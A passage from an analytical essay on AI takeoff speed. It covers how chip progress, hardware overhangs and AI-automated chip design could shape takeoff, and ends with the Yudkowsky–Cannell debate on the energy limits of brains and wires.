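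They also have fewer software improvements left to find. With GATE's default limit of 4 OOMs, 1.7 would remain instead of 2.4. Even with a limit of 12 OOMs, the difference could matter if returns to software research fall linearly. Returns would then fall from Davidson's r of 1.25 to 1.08 by the start of takeoff if chips kept improving, and to 1.01 if they did not. At 1.01, the software loop would stop accelerating almost as soon as AI took over the research.

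A later start also gives developers time to use up the easiest source of growth, which is raising the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing power. In 2023, Davidson estimated that this share could grow by 3 to 4 OOMs, and he expected only 1 to 2 OOMs of this room to remain by 2030. Effective compute grows more slowly once developers can no longer raise the share, which is one reason takeoff in his model tends to be slower when AI is harder to develop.

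Slower chips could also change which kind of AI arrives first. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern considers brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a person's brain. Estimates of the computing power it needs range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ FLOP per second, whereas AI based on new algorithms might need far less, so a chip slowdown would delay emulation and make it more likely that the other kind comes first. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists a slower takeoff among the possible benefits of emulation, but adds that it isn't clear why emulation would be slower. This is a weak reason to think that slower chips could make takeoff faster, and it matters little if emulation would arrive much later than other AI anyway.

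### When software is the last missing piece

A takeoff can be fast without any new chips if it begins with a hardware overhang, because plenty of computing power already exists.

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) starts from several AI researchers' argument that human-level AI should arrive before 2060. These researchers argued that computers will become cheaper and more powerful than the human brain within a few decades, and that people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades after that.

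Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explains that critics usually question the step from better hardware to better software. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without a comparable improvement in AI. One explanation is that AI progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another, so ten thousand people would probably achieve less in a year than a thousand would in ten years.

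Shulman and Sandberg argue that the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on whether computing power or software is the constraint. If computing power is the constraint, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer that anyone can afford. Its developers will have little spare capacity to run more copies, so the explosion can initially grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is the constraint, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing insight. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions. An intelligence explosion should therefore be gradual if it happens early and sudden if it happens late.

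The 2023 growth rates give an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose researchers find the right algorithm ten years after affordable hardware becomes good enough.

| Chip progress during the ten years | Growth in computing power by the time the algorithm arrives |
|---|---|
| FLOP/$ grows 23% a year | 90-fold |
| FLOP/$ grows 11.5% a year | 28-fold |
| FLOP/$ stays the same | 9-fold |

Slower hardware progress also makes takeoff more gradual in this example, as long as the slowdown happens during the wait, before the overhang has built up. A later slowdown doesn't remove the computing power that is already available.

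A late takeoff is linked to a sudden one only when missing software causes the delay. Slow chip progress also delays takeoff, but it doesn't leave developers with more computing power than they need, so Shulman and Sandberg's argument gives no reason to expect it to produce an overhang. Their argument does undermine the assumption that a fast takeoff has to wait for better chips. Sandberg mentions deliberately slowing Moore's law as a precaution against a late breakthrough, though he doubts anyone would want to do it.

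*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom 2014) describes a "computing overhang" in which AI systems copy themselves across cheap hardware until they outnumber people, and may think thousands or millions of times faster. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom argues in his book that faster hardware progress would bring AI sooner, increase the overhang and speed up the intelligence explosion. People would have less chance to respond, and small projects, which may care less about safety, would be more likely to succeed. On balance, he considers faster hardware progress harmful.

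*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that an overhang requires researchers to leave available hardware unused. They would be unlikely to develop a promising system on primitive computers for years and scale it up only once it was nearly superhuman. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, another discussion in the reading group, adds that any overhang is a one-off gain that AI developers have probably used up already.

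Recent spending supports the objection. The cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, and developers would have little reason to increase spending that fast if they had plenty of compute and were waiting for an insight. But an overhang could exist even if every chip were in use, because companies could move chips from serving customers to running AI researchers. Davidson's 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of room in 2030 come from chips that would already be in use for something else. A new algorithm that needed much less compute would have the same effect. An overhang of 10-fold or 100-fold therefore remains plausible.

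### Pauses and overhangs

A pause in AI research could create a hardware overhang even if compute is the constraint today. A contributor to the AI Impacts blog explains that many technologies would not develop such an overhang, because research into the technology itself limits them. Computing power may limit AI instead, and it would keep getting cheaper during a pause. At Davidson's 2023 rate, a ten-year pause would make compute ten times cheaper. Slowing chip progress during the pause would reduce this overhang.

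*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a simple calculation to reach a broader conclusion, that developers can't shrink the overhangs in investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency all at once. It uses the word "overhang" differently, for the progress that remains possible in each of these. The paper models AI capability as the sum of the progress in all three, measured in OOMs, and assumes that the explosive part of takeoff begins when this sum reaches a fixed threshold. If developers get there with less software progress, they must have made more progress in hardware or investment.

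The speed of takeoff depends on which improvements remain when AI reaches the threshold. AI can use up software improvements much faster than it can build supercomputers or replace chips, so a large software overhang leads to a fast takeoff. Pausing software research while hardware progress and spending continue therefore makes takeoff later but faster.

The post also considers how many AI researchers a developer can run when training ends. Under the usual scaling rules, a developer with a hundred times as much training compute trains a model ten times larger on ten times as much data. If training takes the same time as before, the larger computer can run ten times as many copies of the finished model. The post assumes that ten times as many copies do about three times as much research.

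Tripling the rate at which investment grows towards its limit before takeoff raises the maximum speed of takeoff from 25.5 to 28 OOMs a year if the number of copies has no effect, and from 24 to 52 if it does. The post warns that these numbers are illustrative, and they are far too high to be forecasts. The direction of the effect is more credible. The post also reports the same trend when investment grows faster in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model.

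The post likewise concludes that faster progress in chip efficiency leaves more software progress for the takeoff and probably speeds it up. Slower chip progress should do the opposite, as in the example with a start 4 OOMs from now. This reasoning depends on the fixed threshold. If AI instead has to wait for a particular insight, slower chips don't force developers to make more software progress first.

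A commenter objects that the model treats the possible growth in investment as a fixed amount. The largest training run can use only the chips that exist, and the supply of AI chips doubles every couple of years. Developers who delay their spending therefore leave a larger stock of chips available for a later jump, so the model underestimates the benefits of spending more now.

### Is chip progress slowing?

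Vinding bases his first premise partly on a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Their combined performance grew exponentially until about 2013, then more slowly. By 2021, all 500 together were slower than the earlier trend predicted the single fastest machine would be. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, he adds that progress should decline gradually as chips approach a limit, so we should expect to see a slowdown first. A commenter replies that conventional computing could still become about five orders of magnitude more efficient.

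Thorstad (2024), a philosopher who argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, uses Moore's law as an example of ideas getting harder to find. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* cites one leading estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. That decline is mild enough for the chip technology loop to accelerate if AI does the research. If hardware capacity doubled every two years, it doubled more than 21 times over this period, while an 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore supported about five doublings of capacity, which agrees with Davidson's estimate of r.

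Brian Chau, writing soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, is pessimistic for a different reason. He argues that most of the improvement in AI hardware came from reorganizing chips to do many calculations in parallel, with low-level instructions tailored to machine learning. He compares the older methods to a nuclear power plant that runs an enormous flashlight pointed at solar panels. Removing the flashlight saves a lot of energy, but only once. He expects the methods behind recent progress to stagnate within ten years, if they haven't already, and puts the chance of human-level AI by 2043 below 5%.

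In *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, Veedrac (2021) agrees that the move to specialized chips was a one-time gain, but sees no slowdown in the growth of transistor density, which has doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century. The industry's roadmap would allow GPUs to become about 20 times denser than in 2021. After that, manufacturers could stack layers of circuits. A block three centimeters wide with 100 layers would hold 100 trillion transistors, about 50 times as many as the largest AI processor then available, which took up most of a silicon wafer.

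Veedrac concedes that such trends can end abruptly. Shrinking transistors also used to make them much faster, but that stopped in the 2000s, and the price of computer memory stopped falling steadily around 2010. A bigger weakness is energy efficiency, which determines how much power a dense stack of circuits needs and how much heat it gives off. Veedrac admits in an end note that the article should have discussed it. In the comments, Veedrac expects the planned improvements to prevent a serious problem until about 2028 but is less sure about the longer term.

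Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when the slowdown will happen. Its model is based on data from 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and attributes almost all the progress to transistor size and the number of processing cores. In the median simulation, transistors reach their minimum size in 2030 and the number of cores reaches its limit in 2033. But the model leaves out stacked circuits, which are Veedrac's main hope, and the specialized units that do most of the arithmetic in AI chips.

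Price data since 2023 support the optimists. FLOP/$ has been doubling every 1.7 years, although lower profit margins and smaller number formats account for some of the gain. Energy data are closer to Chau's prediction, since much of the recent gain in operations per joule came from using fewer bits per number, which designers can do only a few times.

The pessimists' broader forecasts have been inaccurate. Vinding thought growth in the largest training runs had stopped after 2018, but training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chau advised economists to assume that AI's abilities would stay relatively close to their 2023 level, but by 2026 the best model was designing AI experiments that used compute more efficiently than human experts' best attempts.

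### When slower chips would matter

Slower chip progress would slow takeoff if compute limits AI both before and during takeoff, and if takeoff lasts for years. The effect would be strongest if researchers need ever larger experiments, because software progress would then slow too. It would also be stronger if chip progress slowed early enough to prevent a hardware overhang.

Slowing Moore's law would make almost no difference to a takeoff that lasts only a year or two because, as Eth and Davidson point out, software gains on existing hardware don't depend on manufacturing new chips. Even if researchers were short of compute for experiments, better chips would arrive too late to help much. A slowdown would also come too late to matter if a large hardware overhang already existed.

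Slower chip progress could make takeoff sharper if regulation or a lack of research, rather than physics, causes the slowdown. In the example where chips stop improving for 17 years, takeoff starts five years later and FLOP/$ is 1.7 OOMs, or about 50 times, lower than it would otherwise have been. If physics caused the halt, those improvements were never possible. But if a government caused it and later lifted the restrictions, AI researchers could find many of them quickly, because returns to chip research would still be high. The industry would also be spending three times as much on chips as it would have been at the earlier start date, so it could produce the new designs in larger numbers. Computing power could then rise much faster than if chip progress had never stopped.

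Physical limits on chips may come too late to slow a fast takeoff. Epoch AI's median dates for the end of progress in conventional GPUs are 2030 to 2033, while the AI Futures Project expects that an AI able to replace human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If both forecasts are right, a fast takeoff would be over before chips stopped improving, and the limit would mainly lengthen a takeoff that was already slow.

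## Automated chip research: how fast it could use up the headroom

Forecasts that conventional chips will stop improving in the early 2030s assume that people keep doing the research. If AI took over that research and worked much faster, chips could approach those limits sooner, perhaps during a takeoff rather than after it. AI already does some chip design, and the evidence for this ranges from chip layouts used in Google's data centers to startups' press releases.

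### AlphaChip and its critics

The oldest and most disputed case is Google's AlphaChip. It places the large components of a circuit, such as memory arrays, on an empty grid one at a time, then receives a score based on wire length and crowding. It learns from many such attempts. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that it produces layouts in hours instead of the weeks or months people need, and that Google used it in three generations of its TPU AI chips. According to The Decoder, AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts, and 25 blocks of a later generation, Trillium, with wires 6.2% shorter.

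*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that AlphaChip did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that the test was unfair because the critics gave AlphaChip no practice on other circuits, stopped its training early and used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without such practice to approach the result it reached in six hours with it. They also describe a blind test from 2020, in which Google's engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. *Nature*, which had published the original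 AlphaChip paper, investigated the complaints and let the paper stand with an addendum.

The critics then revised their study to meet most of these objections. They started from Google's pre-trained model, collected experience with 256 processes instead of 26, doubled the training and added circuits in 7-nanometer technology. Annealing and human experts still did better, using less computation. Cheng and colleagues add that by November 2025 Google had not released all the data and code needed to reproduce its results. Igor Markov, another critic, told Communications of the ACM that AlphaChip is slower than annealing and much slower than commercial software. Goldie and colleagues object that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

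The public tests favor the critics, while Google's best evidence comes from chips that outsiders can't examine. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that the layouts are good, but it doesn't suggest that annealing would have done worse. The dispute hardly matters for the headroom, because even if wires used all of a chip's energy, making them 6.2% shorter would save less than 0.03 OOMs.

### From single circuits to whole processors

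In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites and tests code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily. Google's ordinary design software later found the same saving without AI, so the example shows that AI can edit a real chip design, but not that it found something other tools would miss.

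By 2026, AI agents were designing complete processors. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word specification, and within 12 hours it had designed and tested a simple processor and produced a layout. In simulation, the processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz and performed about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that a new version could handle tasks 80 times larger. In about 80 hours, it designed an accelerator for running language models, based on a compression method that Google had announced only in March. The accelerator works on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to try out a design before manufacturing it.

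In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured the largest improvement. They used agents running on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to improve BOOM, an open-source processor that Berkeley researchers had developed for more than a decade. Some agents studied parts of the processor and proposed changes, while others implemented the proposals, shortened the slowest signal paths or merged successful designs. The agents could not see or alter the system that scored their work, which prevented some kinds of cheating.

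In less than a month, the agents made BOOM 2.34 times faster. It completed 85% more instructions per clock cycle, and the clock ran 27% faster. Cui and colleagues checked the result on a standard set of programs with more than 30 trillion instructions. The new processor takes up 33% more area, so its speed per unit of area rose about 1.8-fold, or 0.25 OOMs. Some of this gain was probably catching up with commercial processors, which contain decades of improvements that a small academic team could never have added. People also spent many months designing the system of agents.

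Testing is still a weakness. Krishna and colleagues note that finding errors often accounts for more than half the cost of a new chip, since nobody can patch a finished circuit. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, without human help, turned a written specification into the layout of a small system-on-chip, a processor combined with supporting circuits. The layout passed the physical checks that precede manufacturing. But when the agent wrote automatic checks for 83 other designs, those checks caught only 18% of deliberately planted faults, up from 10% for the underlying language model alone.

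Startups claim larger time savings. Architect Labs announced in August that its AI had designed and verified an AI accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls it "a prototype and a projection" because Redwood so far runs only on an FPGA. Another startup, Cognichip, claims it can cut design from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys, an established supplier, plans to make seven chip-design agents generally available by the end of 2026.

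### A chip that OpenAI's models helped design

OpenAI's Jalapeño is better evidence, because it is a physical chip made with an advanced manufacturing process. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the team took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the usual time for such a chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and get about 16 months.

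Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips when running three public language models. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Jalapeño still produced more text per unit of energy than Rubin did in its best published results, though the two cost about the same per unit of output.

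AI's measured contribution to the hardware is much smaller than the total gain. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI reduced the area of the chip's matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic, by 10%, and that of another set of arithmetic units by 8%. Each saving is worth less than 0.05 OOMs. The rest of the improvement comes from memory and networking choices, a newer manufacturing process and a design intended only for running language models. AI also writes code for the finished chip, and on selected parts of one model this code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. That speedup is software progress, even though it makes the hardware look better.

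It is also unclear how much AI shortened the schedule. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its models with accelerating only "parts of the design and optimization process", and also credited Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between the two companies' engineers. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the companies had used AI extensively. Shan and colleagues think the schedule shows that AI really does speed up chip design, but they also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team.

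### Better circuits and better manufacturing

All these systems arrange existing kinds of transistor, and none has invented a new transistor, material or way to print smaller features. Better circuits can avoid wasted operations and move data shorter distances, but most of the headroom probably lies elsewhere. More than half of Forethought's roughly 6 OOMs lie beyond the limits of CMOS and would require new devices. Much of the remaining progress within CMOS also depends on smaller transistors and better wires.

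Circuit design suits AI agents because a simulator can score each attempt. Cui and colleagues' agents tested every proposal on 128 samples of real programs, and could repair and retest any design that failed. A proposed transistor, by contrast, has to work in a laboratory and then in mass production, where heat, impurities and tiny variations can ruin it.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Berkeley's agents worked with data for an obsolete 130-nanometer process because confidentiality agreements barred the team from showing them the details of a modern one. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of the industry, describes data and proprietary designs as the main barriers to entry, since most real designs and engineering experience stay inside chip companies. AI could overcome these barriers if those companies used it themselves, as several now do.

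### How long would 6 OOMs last?

This estimate of how quickly AI could exhaust the headroom assumes 6 OOMs of headroom and a starting value of 5.2 for r, from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*. Cumulative chip research has recently grown by about 5.4% a year, so all past research equals about 1 ÷ 0.054 = 18.5 years of work at the present pace. If AI makes research 100 times as fast, Davidson's guess at the maximum without more laboratory equipment, each calendar year adds 100 years of work at the present pace.

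If r stays constant, x OOMs of progress require cumulative research to grow by a factor of 10^(x/r). The time needed is

t = (18.5 ÷ 100) × [10^(x/r) − 1]

The −1 subtracts the research that people have already done. For 3 OOMs, cumulative research must grow 3.8-fold, which takes about half a year.

If r instead falls in proportion to the headroom left, as in Davidson's model, the formula becomes

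t = (18.5 ÷ 100) × [(H ÷ (H − x))^(2.3 × H/r) − 1]

Here H is the total headroom, 6 OOMs, and r is the starting value. The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10.

| Progress | Time if r stays at 5.2 | Time if r falls with the headroom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1.2 months | 1.4 months |
| 2 OOMs | 3 months | 4 months |
| 3 OOMs | 6 months | 1 year |
| 4 OOMs | 11 months | 3 years |
| 5 OOMs | 1.5 years | 21 years |
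| 5.4 OOMs | 1.8 years | 84 years |
| 6 OOMs | 2.5 years | never |

With falling returns, cumulative research has to grow 6.3-fold each time the remaining headroom halves. The first halving covers 3 OOMs and takes a year, the second covers 1.5 OOMs and takes about six years, and the third covers 0.75 OOMs and takes about 39 years. To get within a tenth of the limit, the industry needs 454 times all the research it has ever done, or about 8,400 years of present effort.

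A ceiling could therefore barely slow the first half of the efficiency gains but almost stop the last part. The first 2 OOMs take only about five weeks longer than they would with constant returns, so the ceiling would hardly affect a takeoff that needed no more than 2 OOMs from chips. A takeoff that needed 5 OOMs would stall for decades.

Under the lower CMOS ceiling, which leaves 2.7 OOMs of headroom, AI would use up half the headroom in three months and nine-tenths in less than three years. Further progress would then depend on a successor to CMOS.

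The assumption that r declines in a straight line matters as much as the position of the ceiling. If returns stayed high until just before the limit, the first column would be more accurate, and AI could exhaust nearly all 6 OOMs in about two and a half years. There are no data on returns close to a physical limit, because chips have never been near one.

### How fragile the numbers are

The calculation combines r, which Davidson measured for FLOP/$, with Forethought's headroom, which is in FLOP/J. Some gains in FLOP/$ save no energy, so r for FLOP/J could be well below 5.2.

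Published summaries of r also differ, apparently by mistake. 80,000 Hours writes that doubling investment in chips has led to "five times" the computing power, which would make r only 2.3. But its own historical figures imply about five doublings of computing power, in line with Forethought's version.

The hundredfold speedup is a guess, since nobody has automated this research. A hundred times as much research could also produce less than a hundred times as much progress if some of the work is duplicated. The table changes one assumption at a time, while keeping 6 OOMs of headroom and falling returns.

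| Assumption | Time for 3 OOMs | Time for 5.4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1 year | 84 years |
| Research is 11 times as fast, not 100 | 9 years | 760 years |
| r starts at 2.6, not 5.2 | 7 years | 38,000 years |
| 100 times the effort does only 10 times the work | 6 years | 75 years |
| Half the research can't be sped up | 49 years | 4,200 years |

In the row for duplicated effort, the true r is 10.4 because duplication must have made past research less effective too, and past research equals 37 years of effective effort at the present rate. The first half takes six times as long because each year's research achieves less. The last part takes slightly less time because every increase in effective research has a larger effect.

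The last row is the most relevant to current evidence. If every advance needed equal amounts of circuit design and laboratory work, and AI sped up only the design, research would become at most twice as fast, even if design were instant. The real split is probably more flexible, since better design can make up for some missing progress in manufacturing. But the AI systems of 2026 provide almost no evidence about how much AI could speed up the laboratory work.

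### From a research result to a working chip

The times above cover only research. A better chip also has to be manufactured and delivered to data centers, and manufacturing AI chips takes far longer than designing some of the 2026 prototypes did.

| Step | Time at present |
|---|---|
| Initial design to tape-out | usually 2 to 3 years, 9 months for Jalapeño |
| Tape-out to first working chips | about 6 months for Jalapeño |
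| First working chips to large-scale production | about 1.5 years for Jalapeño |
| Building a new chip factory | about 2 years |
| Developing a new kind of lithography | more than 10 years |
| Replacing half of the AI chips in use | about 1 year |

OpenAI sent Jalapeño's design to the factory in November 2025 and was testing real chips by about May 2026. It plans to start using them in its data centers by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output late in the year.

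Cutting design from 30 months to nine would shorten this process from about 55 months to 34. Even if AI could design the chip instantly, 25 months would remain. Huxiu reports that AI is already reducing the usual design cycle of 18 to 24 months to less than a year, so much of the possible reduction in design time may come soon. Better simulation could also save time by preventing a second manufacturing run. Mistakes are also expensive, because a single set of the masks used to print a 2-nanometer chip costs more than $30 million, according to Krishna and colleagues.

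New lithography takes even longer. The current generation of machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light, took more than a decade to go from ASML's first prototypes to mass production. AI might shorten the research, but chipmakers would still have to wait for the machines and learn to use them.

The installed stock of chips turns over faster than these delays suggest. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year. At that rate, each year's output about equals everything produced before, so a design that took over all production would make up about half of all AI chips after a year. More efficient chips can also go into existing data centers without needing more electricity. This is a large advantage at present because OpenAI is short of power for its data centers, and new grid connections take much longer than new chips.

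Physical testing could slow the research itself. Suppose AI designs chips instantly but has to manufacture and test each generation before it can design the next, and each generation doubles efficiency. Three OOMs would then take about ten generations. At six months per generation, that is five years, rather than the one year in the calculation. If AI could safely make tenfold improvements between tests, the same progress would take three generations, or 18 months.

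Experts disagree about how far AI could shorten the factory delays. GATE assumes factories never get easier to build, which Ryan Greenblatt disputes. Forethought expects the delays to shrink as AI improves, because AI will automate the fastest parts of the process first and can then work on the slower ones.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves by at least 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) within months. Before software progress slows, the resulting AI greatly shortens the delays in chip technology and production. In another scenario, the software explosion ends after about 3 OOMs, and chip progress starts slowly because the delays are still long. The same chip-research calculation could apply to either scenario, but new chips would arrive years later in the second.

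Forethought also argues that very fast production is physically possible, since fruit flies, each with its own brain, can double in number within days. It admits that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run many kinds of software, and that flexible computers might take longer to make. The comparison suggests that physics doesn't require a two-year wait for a factory. But it doesn't show how AI would replace a supply chain that depends on extremely pure materials and machines from thousands of specialized suppliers, or how long that would take.

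## Yudkowsky and Cannell on whether superintelligence would build far better computers

A superintelligence might not need today's chip supply chain if it could invent a different kind of computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since the 2000s that it could, and that the human brain shows how much room there is for improvement. Jacob Cannell, an AI engineer with a background in graphics programming, replied in 2022 and 2023 that brains and chips are both close to their practical limits. Much of the argument that followed was about the energy needed to send a bit along a wire.

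### From self-improvement to molecular computers

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a version of the software loop that he calls recursive self-improvement. He expects a self-improving AI to also look for faster ways of acting on the physical world. In his example, it works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, and finds someone to mix the products. The resulting proteins form simple molecular machines, which build better ones. He imagines this taking about a week.

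The same essay estimates that a synapse, the connection between two neurons, uses more than a million times the Landauer limit for each operation. Yudkowsky concludes that physics would allow a brain a million times as fast as ours, even without reversible computing. In late 2021, Yudkowsky estimated that the brain was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, in a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He reasoned that neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fiber before they can fire again.

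The best-known design for a molecular computer is in engineer Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992). Rods about a nanometer wide slide through a rigid housing. Each rod carries knobs, and the rod's position determines whether they block other rods, so a set of rods can work as a logic gate. Drexler calculated that a gate would switch in about 0.1 nanoseconds and lose less than 10⁻²¹ joules. A whole computer would perform about 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. Current AI chips perform about a thousandth as many operations per joule, and each operation usually involves less computation than an instruction.

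Drexler estimates that each gate in his design would lose about a third of the Landauer limit for erasing a bit. The loss can be below the limit because the rods can slide back to their starting positions without erasing anything. This makes the design a form of reversible computing, though nobody has built such a computer.

### Cannell's case that the brain is efficient

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) uses the brain as a benchmark for how much hardware could improve after AI reaches human level. If the brain is 6 orders of magnitude from the practical limits, chips could improve by about that much after matching it. This would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, and an intelligence explosion could make it much faster. If the brain is already close to those limits, little room for improvement will remain once AI matches it, and takeoff will be slower.

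Cannell first considers how much energy a reliable bit needs. At room temperature, a bit that uses about the Landauer minimum, 0.02 electronvolts (eV), is wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 eV, the error rate is about 1%. Cannell uses 1 eV, roughly 50 times the minimum, as the energy needed for a reliable bit. At that energy, a chip with as many transistors as a modern GPU would make about two errors a month.

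Cannell treats each synaptic operation as the multiplication of an incoming signal by a stored weight, with up to eight bits of precision, rather than as a single bit flip. The brain does this with a flow of charged particles. Random noise in the flow limits precision, so eight bits take about 100,000 particles. He estimates that these operations need at least 0.1 to 1 watt across the whole brain, and that sending signals between neurons needs about another watt. The brain uses about 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its kind of machine.

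He puts GPUs 1 to 2 OOMs from their own limit, somewhat closer than the 2.3 OOMs that Ho and colleagues estimate for CMOS.

### How much work does a synapse do?

Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), a contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel ran on the forum LessWrong. Each signal at a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules, which the cell must pump back. Yudkowsky could not see how a system with so many irreversible steps could be within three orders of magnitude of the maximum efficiency. He also doubted that any physical equivalent of multiplication must use 100,000 times as much energy as erasing a bit.

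Cannell replied that a synapse also stores the weight, updates it during learning and amplifies the signal. A digital circuit that did all this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. If each transistor used 1 eV, or 10 eV including wiring, one operation would use at least 100,000 to a million eV.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a writer using the name DaemonicSigil objects that nothing in physics requires analog multiplication. A digital multiplication of two eight-bit numbers needs to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 eV. Reliability doesn't have to require 50 times more energy either. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier to protect it from noise, but a computer can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit.

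These estimates are easier to compare as energy per operation. Cannell's lower figure for the brain is 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or about 620,000 eV per operation.

| Estimate of the minimum for one synaptic operation | Energy | Brain's energy use ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| DaemonicSigil, digital multiplication | 0.3 eV | 2 million |
| Implied by Yudkowsky's half a million | 1.2 eV | 500,000 |
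| Cannell, analog multiplication | 6,000 eV | 100 |
| Cannell, conventional digital circuit for a whole synapse | 100,000 to 1,000,000 eV | 6 to 0.6 |

Like Forethought's Landauer estimate, the upper two rows don't count intermediate results, so only reversible circuits could approach them. Cannell's estimates are better guides to conventional circuits. The last row suggests that a conventional circuit could use more energy than the synapse it replaced.

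None of the rows gives the number of synaptic operations that thinking requires. One commenter compared the brain to a container of gas. Simulating the particles might take 10¹⁵ operations per second, but that doesn't mean the gas is doing useful computation. Engineers can often remove much of an artificial neural network without changing what it does, and the same might be true of a brain. Cannell reasonably considers this a question about software, but that means his hardware estimate can't show how much energy a mind needs.

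### The energy cost of a wire

In most computers, moving bits uses more energy than calculating with them. *Brain Efficiency* derives a minimum cost by treating a wire as a row of tiny computers:

1. A reliable bit takes about 1 eV, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.
2. The smallest useful section of wire is about a nanometer long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with that energy.
3. Each section copies the bit from its neighbor and erases the bit it held before, so it loses about 1 eV.
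4. A millimeter contains a million such sections, so sending one bit a millimeter costs about 100 femtojoules (fJ, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules).

With only 0.1 eV per section and complex error correction, the energy required falls to about 10 femtojoules. Wires on real chips use tens to hundreds of femtojoules per bit per millimeter. Cannell took this match as strong evidence for his model and concluded that wires would hardly improve.

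By his numbers, running a brain-sized network on a GPU takes a lot of power because the network's connection weights, about 10¹⁵ bits, have to travel about 3 centimeters from memory to the processor. Reading them once takes 3,000 joules, so reading them 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, which is about 10,000 times less data.

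### What physicists said about the wire

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics, rejects the third step. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), he points out that metal conducts, so a short wire on a chip is at nearly the same voltage along its whole length. When one end goes from low to high, the rest follows almost at once. The sections of the wire never hold different bits, so there is nothing to copy or erase.

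On his account, a wire uses energy because it has capacitance, and each change of voltage means charging or discharging it. The energy is roughly

energy per bit = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* estimates the capacitance of a chip's wires at 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per meter. With that value, the two models' results are similar at 1 volt but very different at lower voltages.

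| Voltage | Capacitance formula, fJ per bit per mm | Cannell's model, fJ per bit per mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | 65 | about 100 |
| 0.1 volts | 0.65 | about 10 |
| 0.01 volts | 0.0065 | 10 to 100 |

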